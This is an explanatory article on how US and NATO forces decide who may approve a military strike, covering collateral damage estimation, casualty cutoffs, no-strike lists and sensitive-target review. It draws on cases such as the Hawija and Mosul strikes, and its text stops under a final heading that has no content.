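# Who may approve a military strike: engagement authority levels and sensitive-target approval

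## What does it mean to hold authority over a strike?

A military strike usually needs approval, and armed forces write down in advance who may give it. A commander close to the fighting can approve some strikes, but others need a general at headquarters, and a few need a defence secretary or head of government. The decision tends to go to a higher level when an attack may kill more civilians or the site is more politically sensitive. The sequence of people who must review or approve a strike is its approval chain. The United States and NATO publish much of their doctrine on these chains, so outsiders know their procedures better than those of most other armed forces.

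Suppose a brigade commander may approve strikes in which the staff expect no civilian deaths. A drone crew finds an armed group storing rockets in a barn, a kilometre from the nearest house. The commander studies the evidence and approves an attack. Another crew then finds the same kind of rockets in a garage on an inhabited street, and the staff estimate that a strike would kill three people who live next door. The commander cannot approve this strike, so the decision goes to the general above, who may approve it.

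The brigade commander's orders contain an allocation rule, which determines who decides. They did not require the attack on the barn, and they do not forbid the attack on the garage. An outcome rule, such as "never attack a hospital that is only treating the sick," determines what the decision must be. The limit of zero civilian deaths only determines when the decision passes to the general, though it may feel like a prohibition to the brigade commander.

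Philosophers have long argued over whether right conduct can be codified, meaning written as rules that someone without moral judgement could apply correctly. Armed forces write rules for almost everything. If they assign their hardest decisions to a person instead of settling them by rule, that looks like evidence that right conduct cannot be codified, though they might have other reasons for doing so.

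### Target engagement authority

The brigade commander holds target engagement authority over the barn. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) defines this as "the authority granted to a Commander to approve target engagement". Under its accompanying note, a commander who has received the authority may delegate it further only if the original grant permits. Before doing so, the commander must consider the kind of target, the level of risk, the weapons or other means involved, and the likely harm to civilians and their property (collateral damage). The targeting annex of each operation plan lists who holds the authority.

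Below the very top, commanders hold authority only over certain kinds of strikes. A colonel, for example, may approve strikes on certain targets, up to a certain level of expected harm, and sometimes only with certain weapons. Joint Staff J7's *Authorities* (2016), written by American military trainers, describes authority as the "left and right limits" of a commander's freedom of action. It adds that commanders must use guidance from above to work out what they should do within those limits, as well as what they can do.

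Validating a target is easy to mistake for approving a strike on it. Operations staff validate a target by checking that attacking it would serve the commander's objectives and comply with international law and the rules of engagement, and that the sources behind it are credible. A validated target goes onto a joint target list, but this does not yet give permission to attack. NATO keeps a separate, prioritised list, which the force commander approves and which serves as a formal order to engage. In NATO usage, calling something a "target" does not give legal permission to attack it, and someone must still make a legal assessment before any attack.

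Lawyers and other specialists advise on strikes, but NATO says that "commanders are responsible for targeting". It wants legal advisers involved from the beginning, and they may ask for more intelligence if they need it. The US manual on targeting, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60*, likewise has the staff lawyer advise the commander on the law and on how to interpret the rules of engagement.

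Releasing the weapon is also different from approving the strike, although the distinction is not always clear. When aircraft attack an enemy close to friendly troops, the ground commander they are supporting may delegate engagement authority to a controller, a specialist on the ground or in another aircraft who directs the attack. The controller can then clear the crew to release a weapon. The delegation covers only specific engagements, and in NATO the supported commander retains authority and responsibility for every weapon used. A pilot who releases a weapon on a controller's clearance does not hold the authority to approve the strike.

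### The ladder of command

The aircrew and the controller are at the lowest level. The commander of the unit they support is above them, followed by a component commander, who runs all the air, land, sea or special operations forces in the operation. Component commanders answer to the commander of a joint task force, a force drawn from several services for one operation. The task force commander answers to a theatre commander. In the American system, this is the combatant commander, a senior officer responsible for all US forces in a region such as the Middle East. The secretary of defense and the president are at the top, and they review what the Joint Chiefs of Staff call sensitive targets, those with grave civilian, political or environmental risks.

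In NATO, the equivalent of the theatre commander is the Supreme Allied Commander Europe. Above him, instead of a president, is the North Atlantic Council, in which every member government has a seat. For each operation, the council authorises a level of collateral damage. The supreme commander delegates all or part of that authority to the task force commander, who may then give smaller allowances to the component commanders. When a target exceeds the task force commander's authority, the staff refer it to the supreme commander, who can approve it, reject it or take it to the council.

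Each country that lends aircraft to a NATO operation keeps a representative who can veto its part in a particular strike. A NATO commander may therefore hold full authority to approve an attack but have no country willing to carry it out.

NATO publishes a sample matrix for time-sensitive targets, which are important, fleeting targets that commanders want to hit as soon as they appear. The matrix names an approver for each entry and sets a collateral damage level, using a scale NATO borrows from the United States on which a higher number means more danger to civilians.

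| Target | Who may approve | Authorised collateral damage level |
|---|---|---|
| High-threat anti-aircraft missile | Component commander | 4 |
| Loaded Nodong missile launcher | Task force commander | 5 |
| Loaded Scud missile launcher | Task force commander | 5 |
| Political leadership | Supreme Allied Commander Europe | 5 |
| Military leadership | Component commander | 4 |

The table's entries are only illustrative, but they show that urgency alone does not move a decision to a lower level of command. The remarks for both launchers call for immediate attack if NATO forces or key infrastructure are within range, yet the task force commander must still approve the strike. Killing an enemy general requires approval at a lower level than killing an enemy minister. The entry for military leaders also allows killing only if detention is not possible, which is an outcome rule in a table that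 mainly allocates authority. Real orders mix the two kinds of rule freely, so readers have to check each line to tell them apart.

### The law that applies on every rung

The law of armed conflict is just as strict when a higher authority makes the decision. A NATO commander's targeting guidance may be stricter than that law, but never more permissive. Three duties under the law apply to every approval.

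Distinction requires attackers to tell military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only military objectives. Joint Staff J7 give the standard two-part test for objects. The object must contribute effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage. An ordinary garage fails this test, but one where an armed group stores rockets is likely to pass because of its use.

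The proportionality rule then forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. The rule sets no numerical limit on civilian deaths and no formula for weighing them against military advantage. Three expected deaths might be excessive if the target is a crate of old rockets, but not if it is a battery about to fire on a city.

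Precautions are the steps an attacker must take to verify the target and to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. The attacker must do everything feasible, which NATO explains as whatever is practicable in the circumstances, given the information reasonably available. For the garage, this could mean using a smaller bomb or waiting until the family next door goes out. Such a change might reduce the expected deaths to zero again, which would return the decision to the brigade commander. The duty continues after approval. Those carrying out the attack should cancel or suspend it if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

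These duties are outcome rules, and they bind the brigade commander as much as the general. NATO states that a strike inside the approved collateral damage level can still be unlawful, so the task force commander must decide for each target whether the expected harm would be excessive. The staff's casualty estimate aids that judgement but cannot replace it. A brigade commander who approves the attack on the barn because "zero is within my limit" has established only who may decide. The commander must still ask whether the barn is the right target and whether the rockets are in it.

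Allies that use the same levels of engagement authority do not always agree on the rules for what may be struck. Under NATO's text, a hospital that the enemy also uses as a command post keeps its protected status while it still treats patients. The United States recorded a reservation to this passage. In the American view, an object either is a military objective or is not, and NATO's wording would let a force shield a command post by placing it in a working hospital. Two commanders with the same authority, one American and one from a country that accepts the text, could reach opposite conclusions about whether the same hospital is protected.

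Governments and senior commanders also issue rules of engagement, which are orders that set out when, where, against whom and on whose approval force may be used. The official US definition refers to the circumstances in which American forces "will" start or continue combat, but Joint Staff J7 says this is better read as "are authorized to". The rules permit force and leave commanders to decide whether to use it. US commanders always have the authority to use necessary force to defend their units, and NATO's targeting procedures do not limit self-defence, so a patrol under fire does not need to wait for senior approval to fire back.

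Whoever approves a strike also needs positive identification, which means reasonable certainty that the object of attack is a lawful military target. NATO split this into function and location. The drone crew must establish that the building stores rockets and that the coordinates they are about to send are for that building, not the one beside it. The task force commander sets the minimum standard for time-sensitive targets and, in a city, may want confirmation from several kinds of sensor before anyone attacks.

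### Planned and fleeting targets

How carefully a commander can do this depends on the time available. Deliberate targeting covers targets that planners know about in advance. Some are scheduled for a set hour, while others are on call, which means that the staff have prepared the attack and are waiting for the target to appear. Dynamic targeting covers targets that come up during current operations, usually within the present 24 hours. These may be known targets that nobody had selected for that day's attacks, or unexpected ones, like the rockets in the garage.

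The Joint Chiefs of Staff apply the same general intelligence standards to planned and dynamic targets, but concede that staff may know a dynamic target in less detail when the attack begins. An approver may have days to review a planned target but only minutes for a fleeting one, and with a long approval chain the target may move before approval arrives. This is why NATO want engagement authority to rest at "the lowest practical level" wherever possible, while accepting that political considerations may lead the task force commander to keep it. Joint Staff J7 likewise see that delegation speeds decisions but carries risk, which they would manage through trust, clear guidance and a shared understanding of who may do what.

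In September 2025, two levels of command divided authority over a single American operation. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, had reserved approval of the first strikes on suspected drug boats near Venezuela for himself. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported him recalling, "I'm going to be the one to make the call". On 2 September he watched the first attack on one boat live and then, by his own account in *From Denial to Defiance* (2025), left for another meeting. Two people survived. About 41 minutes after the first strike, Admiral Frank Bradley ordered a second, which killed them. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, Bradley explained that part of the boat was still afloat and appeared to hold cocaine.

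In response to the outcry, the White House said that Hegseth had authorised Admiral Bradley to conduct the strikes and that Bradley had acted "well within his authority and the law" (Axios, *White House defends Hegseth and second strike on boat near Venezuela*, 2025). Authority and legality are separate questions. If the White House described Hegseth's delegation correctly, Bradley had the authority to decide. Some members of Congress warned that the deaths could still violate the laws of war, and the legality of the strikes doesn't depend on whether an admiral or the defence secretary ordered them.

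## How is expected civilian harm estimated before a strike?

American forces estimate civilian harm before a strike using a procedure called collateral damage estimation. NATO and several allies use the same procedure or one built to match it. Trained analysts assess whether a particular weapon is likely to hurt civilians near the target and, if so, whether a different weapon or a different way of using it would spare them. If neither change would, they estimate how many civilians the attack would injure or kill. The commander sees the result before deciding.

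The fullest public account is the Joint Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an internal instruction (CJCSI 3160.01B) that the Pentagon later released. It is no longer in force. The Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026) cites edition E, dated 31 July 2024, which is not public. Some details have probably changed since 2015, but the outline seems to have survived, because the school still teaches the same five levels of analysis. Students in its five-day course need a secret clearance and must score 80 percent on both a practical and a written exam. Those who fail either must repeat the course.

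### Five questions and five levels

The Joint Staff boils the method down to five questions, which someone must answer before any attack:

1. Has someone positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians, protected sites or serious environmental hazards within range of the weapon's effects?
3. Could a different weapon, or a different way of using it, reduce the harm and still accomplish the mission?
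4. If not, how many civilian casualties will the attack probably cause?
5. Would the harm be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage, and must the decision go to the next level of command?

Analysts work through these questions in up to five levels, each of which gives a result of "low" or "high". A low result ends the analysis, and the attack may go ahead as far as the estimate is concerned, if the force follows that level's restrictions. A high result at any of the first four levels sends the target to the next level, where the analyst uses finer data and usually accepts tighter restrictions on the weapon. A high result at level 5 is final.

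| Level | What the analyst asks | What a "low" result allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is anything civilian within range of any conventional weapon? | Almost any conventional weapon |
| 2 | Is anything civilian within range of guided weapons in general? | Guided weapons only |
| 3 | Is anything civilian within range of this particular warhead? | That warhead, used as planned |
| 4 | Would its blast damage nearby buildings, even if it went off inside the target or underground? | That warhead, usually with a delayed fuse |
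| 5 | How many civilian casualties would there be? | An attack within the casualty limit, sometimes only by day or by night |

The Joint Staff calls level 1 the most important and complex step. The analyst first confirms that others have identified the target and that the rules of engagement allow an attack on it, and stops if either can't be confirmed. The analyst then outlines the target on an image and marks the civilian buildings around it. A small building counts as much as a large one unless it is clearly uninhabitable, like an animal pen or a house with no roof. If the newest image is more than 90 days old, the analyst must warn the commander of the added risk.

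Some targets need a level 5 estimate however isolated they are. These include dual-use sites (those that serve both civilians and the military), targets where the enemy is holding civilians as human shields, and targets that might release toxic chemicals. For example, a power station that supplies an army base and a town would need a casualty estimate even in an empty desert, and the analyst would count everyone working inside as a civilian unless intelligence showed otherwise.

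A higher level does not always mean much more risk to civilians. CICDE's *Collateral Damage Estimation* (2014), French doctrine designed to work with the American method, treats that risk as constant from level 1 to level 4 because each step up tightens the restrictions on the weapon. The Joint Staff, however, describes a low result at level 4 as carrying a "slightly elevated risk" even with a guided weapon.

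### The hazard radius

The first four levels all depend on a distance that the Joint Staff calls the collateral effects radius. It combines how far a warhead can do harm with an allowance for missing. A bomb may land away from the point it was aimed at, and the target may not be exactly where the coordinates put it. For each of these errors, engineers find the radius that covers 90 percent of cases. They then square the two radii, add them and take the square root. If a bomb lands within 6 metres of its aimpoint 90 percent of the time, and the coordinates are good to within 8 metres equally often, the total error is √(36 + 64), or 10 metres. (These figures are invented. The real radii are in tables on a classified network.)

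The analyst draws a hazard area with this radius around the target. If a civilian building is inside it, the result is high. The barn is a kilometre from the nearest house, so its result is low at the first level whose radius is shorter than a kilometre. The garage has a family next door, so its analysis may continue to level 5.

People just outside the hazard area still face some risk. At levels 1 to 3, the threshold is a less than 10 percent chance of serious wounds to someone standing unprotected on open, rolling ground in a summer-weight uniform. If ten people just beyond the line each faced a risk slightly below 10 percent, the expected number seriously wounded would be just under one. The staff would still report "low", with no casualty figure. *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009), a Pentagon briefing by the Joint Staff, includes a chart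 that puts "NO" against casualties for levels 1 to 4, so a commander who relied on it could mistake a small risk for none.

The test at Level 4 is different because the analyst assumes that civilians are indoors, where walls partly protect them from fragments and the main danger is the building collapsing on them. The test therefore uses a 1 percent threshold for blast damage to the building. The Joint Staff concedes that the effects of debris thrown by the blast "have not been characterized", although forces have seen such debris seriously endanger civilians.

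### Putting a number on the casualties

At level 5 the analyst estimates casualties, which the Joint Staff briefing defines as people injured or killed. Using this method, the staff would therefore have expected three casualties next to the garage, some of whom might survive.

The analyst takes each building within the hazard area and multiplies its length, width and number of floors to get its total floor space. The next step is to judge what fraction of the building the weapon would affect, to the nearest 5 percent. A reference table gives the number of people expected per 1,000 square feet (about 93 square metres) in that type of building, by day, by night and during special events. The estimate for each building is then:

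**casualties = (affected square feet ÷ 1,000) × population density × casualty factor**

The casualty factor is either 1.0, which counts everyone in the affected space as a casualty, or 0.25, which counts a quarter of them. A building normally gets 1.0 if any part of it lies within the inner half of the hazard radius, and 0.25 if it touches only the outer half. Outdoor places such as markets get 1.0 because people there have no walls to shelter them. The analyst adds up the casualty estimates for the buildings, includes any human shields and any separate estimate for a chemical release, and rounds the total up to a whole number.

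Suppose the house next to the garage has two floors, each 40 feet by 25, for a total of 2,000 square feet. If the weapon would affect half of the house, the affected space is 1,000 square feet, and the first term of the formula is 1. If the table gives a density of 2 by day and 4 by night, a factor of 1.0 produces estimates of 2 casualties by day and 4 by night. A factor of 0.25 reduces these to 0.5 and 1, which are both 1 after rounding up.

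The same house and the same bomb can therefore produce quite different answers:

| Assumed people per 1,000 square feet | Estimate at factor 1.0 | Estimate at factor 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 8 | 8 | 2 |

At a factor of 1.0, doubling the density doubles the estimate. The factor has an even larger effect when a building sits near the halfway line of the radius. If one corner of the house crosses into the inner half, the factor rises from 0.25 to 1.0 and the night estimate rises from 1 to 4, although the family inside is not in four times the danger. Smaller judgements also change the estimate. With the factor at 1.0, if the analyst judges that 55 percent of the house is affected instead of half, the night estimate becomes 4.4, which rounds up to 5.

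Rounding up protects civilians a little, but the analyst rounds only once per target. Four identical houses at a factor of 0.25 would each contribute 0.5 by day, for a total of 2. If the analyst rounded each house separately, the total would be 4.

The staff can also use the separate day and night figures to reduce the harm. If the commander's limit allows the 2 casualties expected by day but not the 4 expected at night, the staff can mark the target "day attack only".

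### Where the densities come from

The density table in the released instruction lists homes, schools, hospitals, shops and other types of building, but its cells are empty. Each regional command is responsible for the figures in its own area, and the Joint Staff directs the commands to Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre, to have the tables made. The laboratory's *Human Geography* describes a worldwide database, built with statistics and machine learning, that estimates how many people occupy each type of building by day, by night and during special events.

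*What the People are Within, the Buildings Express Without*, which presents the laboratory's project, calls variation in how people use space the greatest challenge, since it depends on environment and culture among other things. *A Bayesian Machine Learning Model for Estimating Building Occupancy* describes a model that keeps the uncertainty from its data and from expert judgement in the final estimate. But Urban, Piburn and Stewart explain in *Challenges In Modeling Residential Building Occupancy* that their household estimates have no uncertainty range because they treat censuses and surveys as the truth. Such estimates may be sound in peacetime, but in a war a family may have fled or taken in relatives from a town under attack. The military worksheet has room for only one density for each period, so even an analyst with a range would have to pick one number.

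Just Security's *Avoiding Collateral Damage on the Battlefield*, a defence of American practice by people who had served in military operations, stresses that analysts must replace the standard density with current intelligence when they have it. If a drone has watched the house for several days and seen nine people sleep there, the analyst enters nine. The military calls this kind of observation pattern of life. It goes out of date quickly, so the estimate is reliable only while surveillance continues.

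### What the estimate leaves out

The estimate leaves out some dangers. The Joint Staff's method excludes people whose presence nobody can predict, such as pedestrians and drivers passing the target, but analysts must count a crowd they can foresee, such as one at a football match. The method assumes that the weapon works as designed and that the crew delivers it as planned. It also assumes soft soil and rolling terrain, so on flat, open ground the real hazard radius can be much larger than the one in the tables.

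Most direct-fire weapons require no estimate, including tank guns, machine guns, and aircraft guns and rockets up to 105 millimetres. The Joint Staff reasons that these weapons endanger civilians more because of where the rounds land than because of their explosive power. The law of armed conflict still applies, but a helicopter crew could fire rockets into a street without anyone first estimating casualties.

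The method also excludes secondary explosions, in which the attack sets off munitions or fuel at the target. According to the Joint Staff, nobody can consistently measure or predict the damage from these explosions, so commanders should "remain cognizant" of the risk. The estimate of three for the garage would therefore leave out any additional harm from the rockets exploding.

In June 2015 this omission had deadly consequences in Hawija, an Iraqi city then under Islamic State control. Two Dutch F-16s bombed a factory that made vehicle bombs, after American staff vetted the target and an American general approved it. The Intercept (2022) found from military documents that the estimate had flagged only one civilian structure as at risk, a shed. The factory reportedly held more than 18,000 kilograms of explosives. The strike and the explosions it set off killed at least 85 civilians and reportedly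 damaged 6,000 homes.

The chief of targets at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, defended the estimate afterwards as "a perfectly accurate CDE call". It was accurate under the method's rules, which exclude secondary explosions. He also wrote that his staff had spent hours "working and reworking this target" to make the estimate "executable". That work covered only the danger the method measures, and the estimate included no figure for the much larger danger from secondary explosions. He argued that nobody could have foreseen the scale of the blast. Sarah Holewinski Yager, a former Pentagon adviser on human rights, replied that planners can at least know that explosives are present and roughly how large an explosion might be. Her argument seems stronger, because the target was a bomb factory. The edition of the instruction issued six months later still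 excluded secondary explosions.

### Estimates made in a hurry

A full estimate normally comes from certified analysts in an operations centre. In dynamic targeting there may be no time for one, so a controller, an artillery observer or the aircrew may make what the Joint Staff calls a field estimate. They use the same concepts and reference tables but usually give the result aloud over the radio. Commanders should make sure the approval chain includes a certified analyst, and they normally don't allow level 4 analysis in the field. The Joint Staff calls field estimation a "degraded mode" that creates more risk, and it asks forces to record the result for later review.

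Forces sometimes strike without making even an informal estimate. On 17 March 2017 an American aircraft bombed a building in Mosul, in northern Iraq, to kill two snipers who were firing on Iraqi troops. Defense Daily reports that planners made no informal estimate because the threat was immediate and earlier observation suggested that few civilians were likely to be inside. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance for two days. According to the Pentagon, the bomb set off explosives that Islamic State had planted, and more than 100 civilians died. The investigating officer concluded that the general who approved the strike did not know the civilians were there and would have refused if he had.

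A quick estimate might not have saved them, because the planners would have started from the same belief about who was in the building, and the method would have ignored the planted explosives. The formula accounts only for people the staff know or assume to be present. It also depends on the staff having the right target, and the Joint Staff notes that misidentified targets cause most incidents of collateral damage.

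### What is computed and what is judged

Once the inputs are fixed, the calculation requires no moral judgement and little military judgement. Two analysts using the same measurements, densities and radii should reach the same total, which is what the Joint Staff means by calling the method "simple and repeatable".

The inputs depend more on judgement, because the analyst must decide whether people live in a building and how much of it the weapon would affect. Where neighbouring buildings differ, the analyst may base the estimate on the nearest one or the weakest one, or assess each separately. Using the weakest can give a higher casualty estimate. The Joint Staff allows all three approaches but wants analysts to be consistent and to tell the commander what they assumed. Central Command told Defense Daily that the method is not "an algorithm or computer program". Its analysts use software,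 but they have to supply the inputs.

The worksheet quantifies expected civilian harm but has no column for military advantage, so the calculation cannot determine whether the harm would be excessive. French doctrine explicitly states that the estimate neither authorises nor prohibits a strike. The veterans writing in Just Security call the proportionality decision "highly subjective" because it compares civilian harm with military advantage, which are unlike things and each hard to measure.

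This makes the fifth question awkward, because it covers both whether the harm would be excessive and whether the decision must go higher. In the appendix on level 5, the Joint Staff states that the casualty estimate is used to answer questions four and five, but it quotes only the second part of question five there. Staff can compare an estimate of 4 casualties with the limit in their orders to find out who must decide, but they can't tell from the number alone whether the harm would be excessive.

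### How accurate are the estimates?

The Joint Staff warns analysts never to present a level 5 estimate as a precise "casualty count", and says neither they nor their commanders should treat the results as "ground truth, an exact science, or flawless data". These warnings are sensible, but the worksheet undermines them. It gives a single whole number with no margin of error, which can look more exact than the assumptions behind it, and a difference of one casualty can change who approves the strike.

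The Pentagon defends the method as scientifically based. The 2009 Joint Staff briefing describes it as physics-based computer modelling, backed by weapons tests and combat observations, which commanders then apply with informed judgement. It adds that no nation had ever taken such measures to reduce civilian casualties. This defence supports the hazard radii well but the casualty figure much less, since a weapons test can show how far fragments fly, not how many people are in nearby buildings. The same briefing states that there are "no precise means to predict non-combatant demographics".

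It is also unclear whether the method tends to overestimate or underestimate casualties. The radii allow for inaccurate guidance and the final total is rounded up, so it may overestimate casualties in an ordinary strike. The exclusions lower the estimate, and at Hawija they mattered far more than any rounding.

The estimates could be tested by comparing a large number of them with what happened after the strikes. A study for the Joint Staff called for this in 2010. Eight years later, Just Security's *Civilian Casualties* reported that the process "has never been calibrated with real world data" and repeated the call. It added that a better model could also help commanders, because some strikes that now look too dangerous might be approved. Shortly before Joe Biden became president in 2021, Defense Daily noted that the Pentagon had released nothing on how well its estimation software reduced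 civilian casualties. Larry Lewis, an analyst who co-wrote both calls for testing, blamed a lack of dedicated money and of anyone responsible for the work. No public study appears to have made the comparison since.

Some evidence suggests that the process reduces civilian harm. *The U.S. Practice of Collateral Damage Estimation and Mitigation* finds that it dramatically reduces collateral damage when forces follow it, though they cannot always do so in combat. Lewis, in *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties*, partly credits predictive tools with keeping civilian casualties relatively lower than in past operations. Both findings could hold even if the casualty estimates were inaccurate, because an analyst who sees a house inside the hazard area may recommend a smaller bomb regardless of the exact number of casualties predicted.

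A proper test would also need reliable counts of the dead and injured, which are hard to get. American forces often have only video from the air, which may show several bodies in the street but miss dozens under the rubble. Just Security warns that if the counts after strikes are too low, the estimates before them have probably been too low as well. Comparing the two could then make a bad method look accurate.

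## What sends a strike decision to a higher level?

A strike decision can go to a higher level because of a high casualty estimate, the kind of building, the area the weapon's effects could reach or the political consequences of an attack. The Joint Staff's 2015 instruction on collateral damage sets out most of the American triggers. A 2009 Joint Staff briefing adds targets that leaders reserve the right to approve themselves.

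| What the staff find | What happens to the decision |
|---|---|
| Expected casualties above the cutoff at every possible time of attack | It goes to the defence secretary or the president, unless orders delegate it |
| Weapon effects that would cross a border | It goes to the same review |
| A chemical, radiological or environmental hazard | It may go to the same review, even if the casualty estimate is low |
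| Political consequences above a threshold for the operation | It goes to the same review |
| A target that the president or defence secretary has reserved | It goes to one of them |
| A site on the no-strike list | The combatant commander must normally take the site off the list first |
| A site with both civilian and military uses | The staff must estimate casualties, but the decision does not automatically move up |

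### The casualty cutoff

The noncombatant and civilian casualty cutoff value (NCV) is the number of expected civilian casualties above which a strike needs approval from a higher level. The defence secretary or the president sets it for each operation, usually in the rules of engagement. If neither does, the combatant commander may issue one that complies with the law of war and other national guidance. Above this cutoff, someone outside the military normally makes the decision. Commanders further down can have lower limits, like the brigade commander whose limit was zero.

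The staff compare each estimate, for the day, the night and any periodic event such as a religious festival, with the cutoff. If any estimate is at or below the cutoff, the result is "5 Low", and the force may attack only at times when the estimate is within the cutoff. If all the estimates exceed it, the result is "5 High", and the decision goes to the defence secretary or the president unless orders have delegated it.

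Suppose the general above the brigade commander may approve strikes up to a cutoff of 3 casualties. If the estimate for the garage is 2 casualties by day and 4 by night, the garage is rated 5 Low only for a daytime attack. The general can approve a strike in daylight, but at night would have to wait until morning or refer the request to a higher level.

Other cutoffs give other results for the same house and the same bomb:

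| Cutoff | Result | When the force may attack without higher approval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 High | Never |
| 2 | 5 Low | By day |
| 3 | 5 Low | By day |
| 4 | 5 Low | By day or night |

A periodic event can change the first row. If the staff know that the whole family leaves for prayers every Friday at noon, they can enter an estimate of 0 for that hour. The target then becomes 5 Low even with a cutoff of 1, provided the attack takes place during prayers. If relatives gather at the house for a festival instead, the staff may have to rule out those hours.

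"Low" is misleading for some of these strikes. The Joint Staff warn that commanders take on "significant risk of collateral damage" with any target that reaches level 5, which is why a 5 Low target keeps its level 5 label. The staff also apply the cutoff to each target separately. With a cutoff of 3, ten strikes with an estimate of 3 casualties each would all be 5 Low, despite an expected total of 30 casualties. A single strike with an estimate of 4 at all hours would go to the defence secretary.

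The cutoff determines who decides on a strike, not whether the strike is lawful. A strike expected to injure two people could be excessive if it would achieve almost nothing. A 5 Low strike could breach the duty to take precautions if, for instance, the general could spare the family by waiting an hour without losing anything. But a 5 High strike on a missile about to hit a city might be lawful. According to the Joint Staff, nothing in the method "limits or increases the rights and obligations" of any commander under the law of war.

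### Protected and dual-use sites

Each American regional command keeps a no-strike list of places its forces must not attack. The more sensitive of the list's two categories includes hospitals, schools, places of worship, embassies, refugee camps and dams. The other includes homes, markets and public utilities.

A site can lose its protection if the enemy uses it for military purposes, such as storing weapons in a school. Before striking it, the command must move it from the no-strike list to a target list and record the time and reason. Unless a higher authority rules otherwise, only the combatant commander or a designated representative may make this change. A brigade commander who finds rockets in a school therefore needs someone more senior to change its status, even if the building is empty and the casualty estimate is zero. For hospitals, the Joint Staff cite a further condition from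 the Geneva Conventions. Whatever the approver's rank, a hospital loses its protection only after the attacker has given a warning, with a reasonable time limit where appropriate, and the enemy has ignored it.

A protected site near a lawful target does not rule out an attack on that target. If the garage stood beside a school, the garage would still be the target, and the staff would treat the school as a civilian object at risk.

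Dual-use sites, such as a power station that supplies both an army base and a town, always need a casualty estimate, but the decision moves to a higher level only if the estimate exceeds the cutoff or another rule requires it. The commander must judge from current intelligence whether a site is civilian, dual-use or purely military. That judgement can affect who approves the strike, because a building's purely military use does not by itself require a casualty estimate.

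### Effects that spread

A weapon's effects can make a target sensitive even where nobody lives nearby. In the American method, a strike needs approval through the review for sensitive targets if the target is so close to a border that the staff cannot keep the weapon's effects on one side. This would apply to a lone truck in an empty desert, even though a border with no fence or other structure is not a protected object.

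Chemical, biological and radiological hazards leave more room for judgement. The Joint Staff's examples of sites with these hazards include oil refineries, fertiliser plants and paper mills. If the target is such a plant, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, a Pentagon agency that deals with weapons of mass destruction, models the plume that an attack might release. The staff add the agency's casualty figure to their own. They do the same for a plant near the target if they cannot protect it from the weapon. If they can protect it, they need no model, but they must still warn the commander what a stray bomb might hit.

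Any of these hazards "may elevate" a target to the higher review even when the casualty estimate is low. The Joint Staff cite environmental damage and the risk of widening the conflict as reasons. Because a strike could cause flooding, the staff must commission an estimate of the environmental damage when a canal built above ground level lies close enough to the target. They use the estimate to find out whether the target is sensitive. Bombs below the 500-pound class are exempt from this check because their explosive charge is small.

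### Politics and reserved targets

Combatant commanders also label a target sensitive if the likely political consequences exceed a threshold for the operation. The public rules include a formula for casualties but none for political consequences. A government could define the threshold with a list of targets that require its own approval, such as any ministry or television station. Otherwise, someone on the staff has to foresee that a strike would cause trouble with an ally or a neighbour. If nobody does, the decision may never reach the people who would have objected.

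Leaders can remove some of that uncertainty by reserving approval of certain targets for themselves in advance, as Hegseth did with the first boat strikes. According to the 2009 Joint Staff briefing, the president and the defence secretary designate targets that would carry "unacceptable strategic risk" if attacked. Some of these need their approval no matter how much the staff have reduced the danger to civilians.

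Commands also keep a restricted target list of valid military targets that forces may attack only in certain ways or with a named person's approval. A telephone exchange might be on the list because intelligence officers are listening to enemy calls there and would lose the source if a bomb hit it.

Every 5 High target is sensitive because exceeding the casualty cutoff is enough to make a target sensitive. The other triggers can make a target sensitive even if it is not 5 High. The truck near the border or an enemy leader travelling alone might have a casualty estimate of zero and still need approval from Washington.

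### The STAR process

The United States reviews these targets through a process called Sensitive Target Approval and Review (STAR). Public documents show how the review begins and who makes the final decision. The combatant commander identifies the target as sensitive, and the command assembles the information the approver needs to judge proportionality. For the garage with a cutoff of 1, this would include the day and night casualty estimates and the weapon restrictions on which they are based. For a refinery, it would also include the plume analysis. The defence secretary or the president then decides.

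Much of what happens in between is not public. The Joint Staff's 2015 document cites the separate instruction for STAR, CJCSI 3122.06, but does not reproduce it. The document does not explain who reviews a request on its way to the defence secretary, how long the review takes, or which targets the president must decide personally. It also gives no cutoff, because each operation's rules of engagement set one.

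The 2009 briefing describes the ordinary route for strikes under US Central Command in more detail. Targeting cells at the headquarters in Afghanistan, the regional air operations centre and Central Command worked on the damage estimate together, with help from intelligence agencies when necessary. The staff contacted the units the strike would affect, briefed the commander and relayed the commander's decision to everyone involved. If a STAR request starts the same way, several headquarters may have examined the target before the request leaves the theatre.

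### Sensitive targets in NATO

NATO defines a sensitive target as one whose approval requires review at the alliance's strategic level, at national level, or both. The North Atlantic Council can tell the supreme commander to identify such targets while planning an operation. Once the staff have validated these targets, they go on the restricted target list, and only the authority that imposed a restriction can lift it.

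During the operation, the task force commander must refer any target that exceeds the commander's authority or falls outside the categories the council approved. The commander must also refer attacks on restricted targets and requests to take a site off the no-strike list. A Strategic Targeting Board at the supreme commander's headquarters examines the request and may return it for more work. A Target Clearance Board then presents it to the supreme commander, who can take it to the council.

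Member countries may run their own STAR processes for targets that NATO does not consider sensitive. A strike can therefore have the supreme commander's approval and still have to wait for a minister in the country that owns the aircraft. NATO asks countries to declare these targets early so that planners can allow for the delay. In Afghanistan in 2009, according to the Joint Staff briefing, the approval rules depended on whether the aircraft or other weapon platform was American. Switching from an American aircraft to another country's could therefore change who had to approve an attack on the same building.

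The targeting annex of NATO's operation plan sets out who holds engagement authority, how to recognise a sensitive target, and the casualty estimate at which staff must notify a higher level. NATO adds that some countries instead have a casualty threshold that they "must remain within". For their forces, the threshold may be a prohibition, which would make it an outcome rule.

### Routes that avoid escalation

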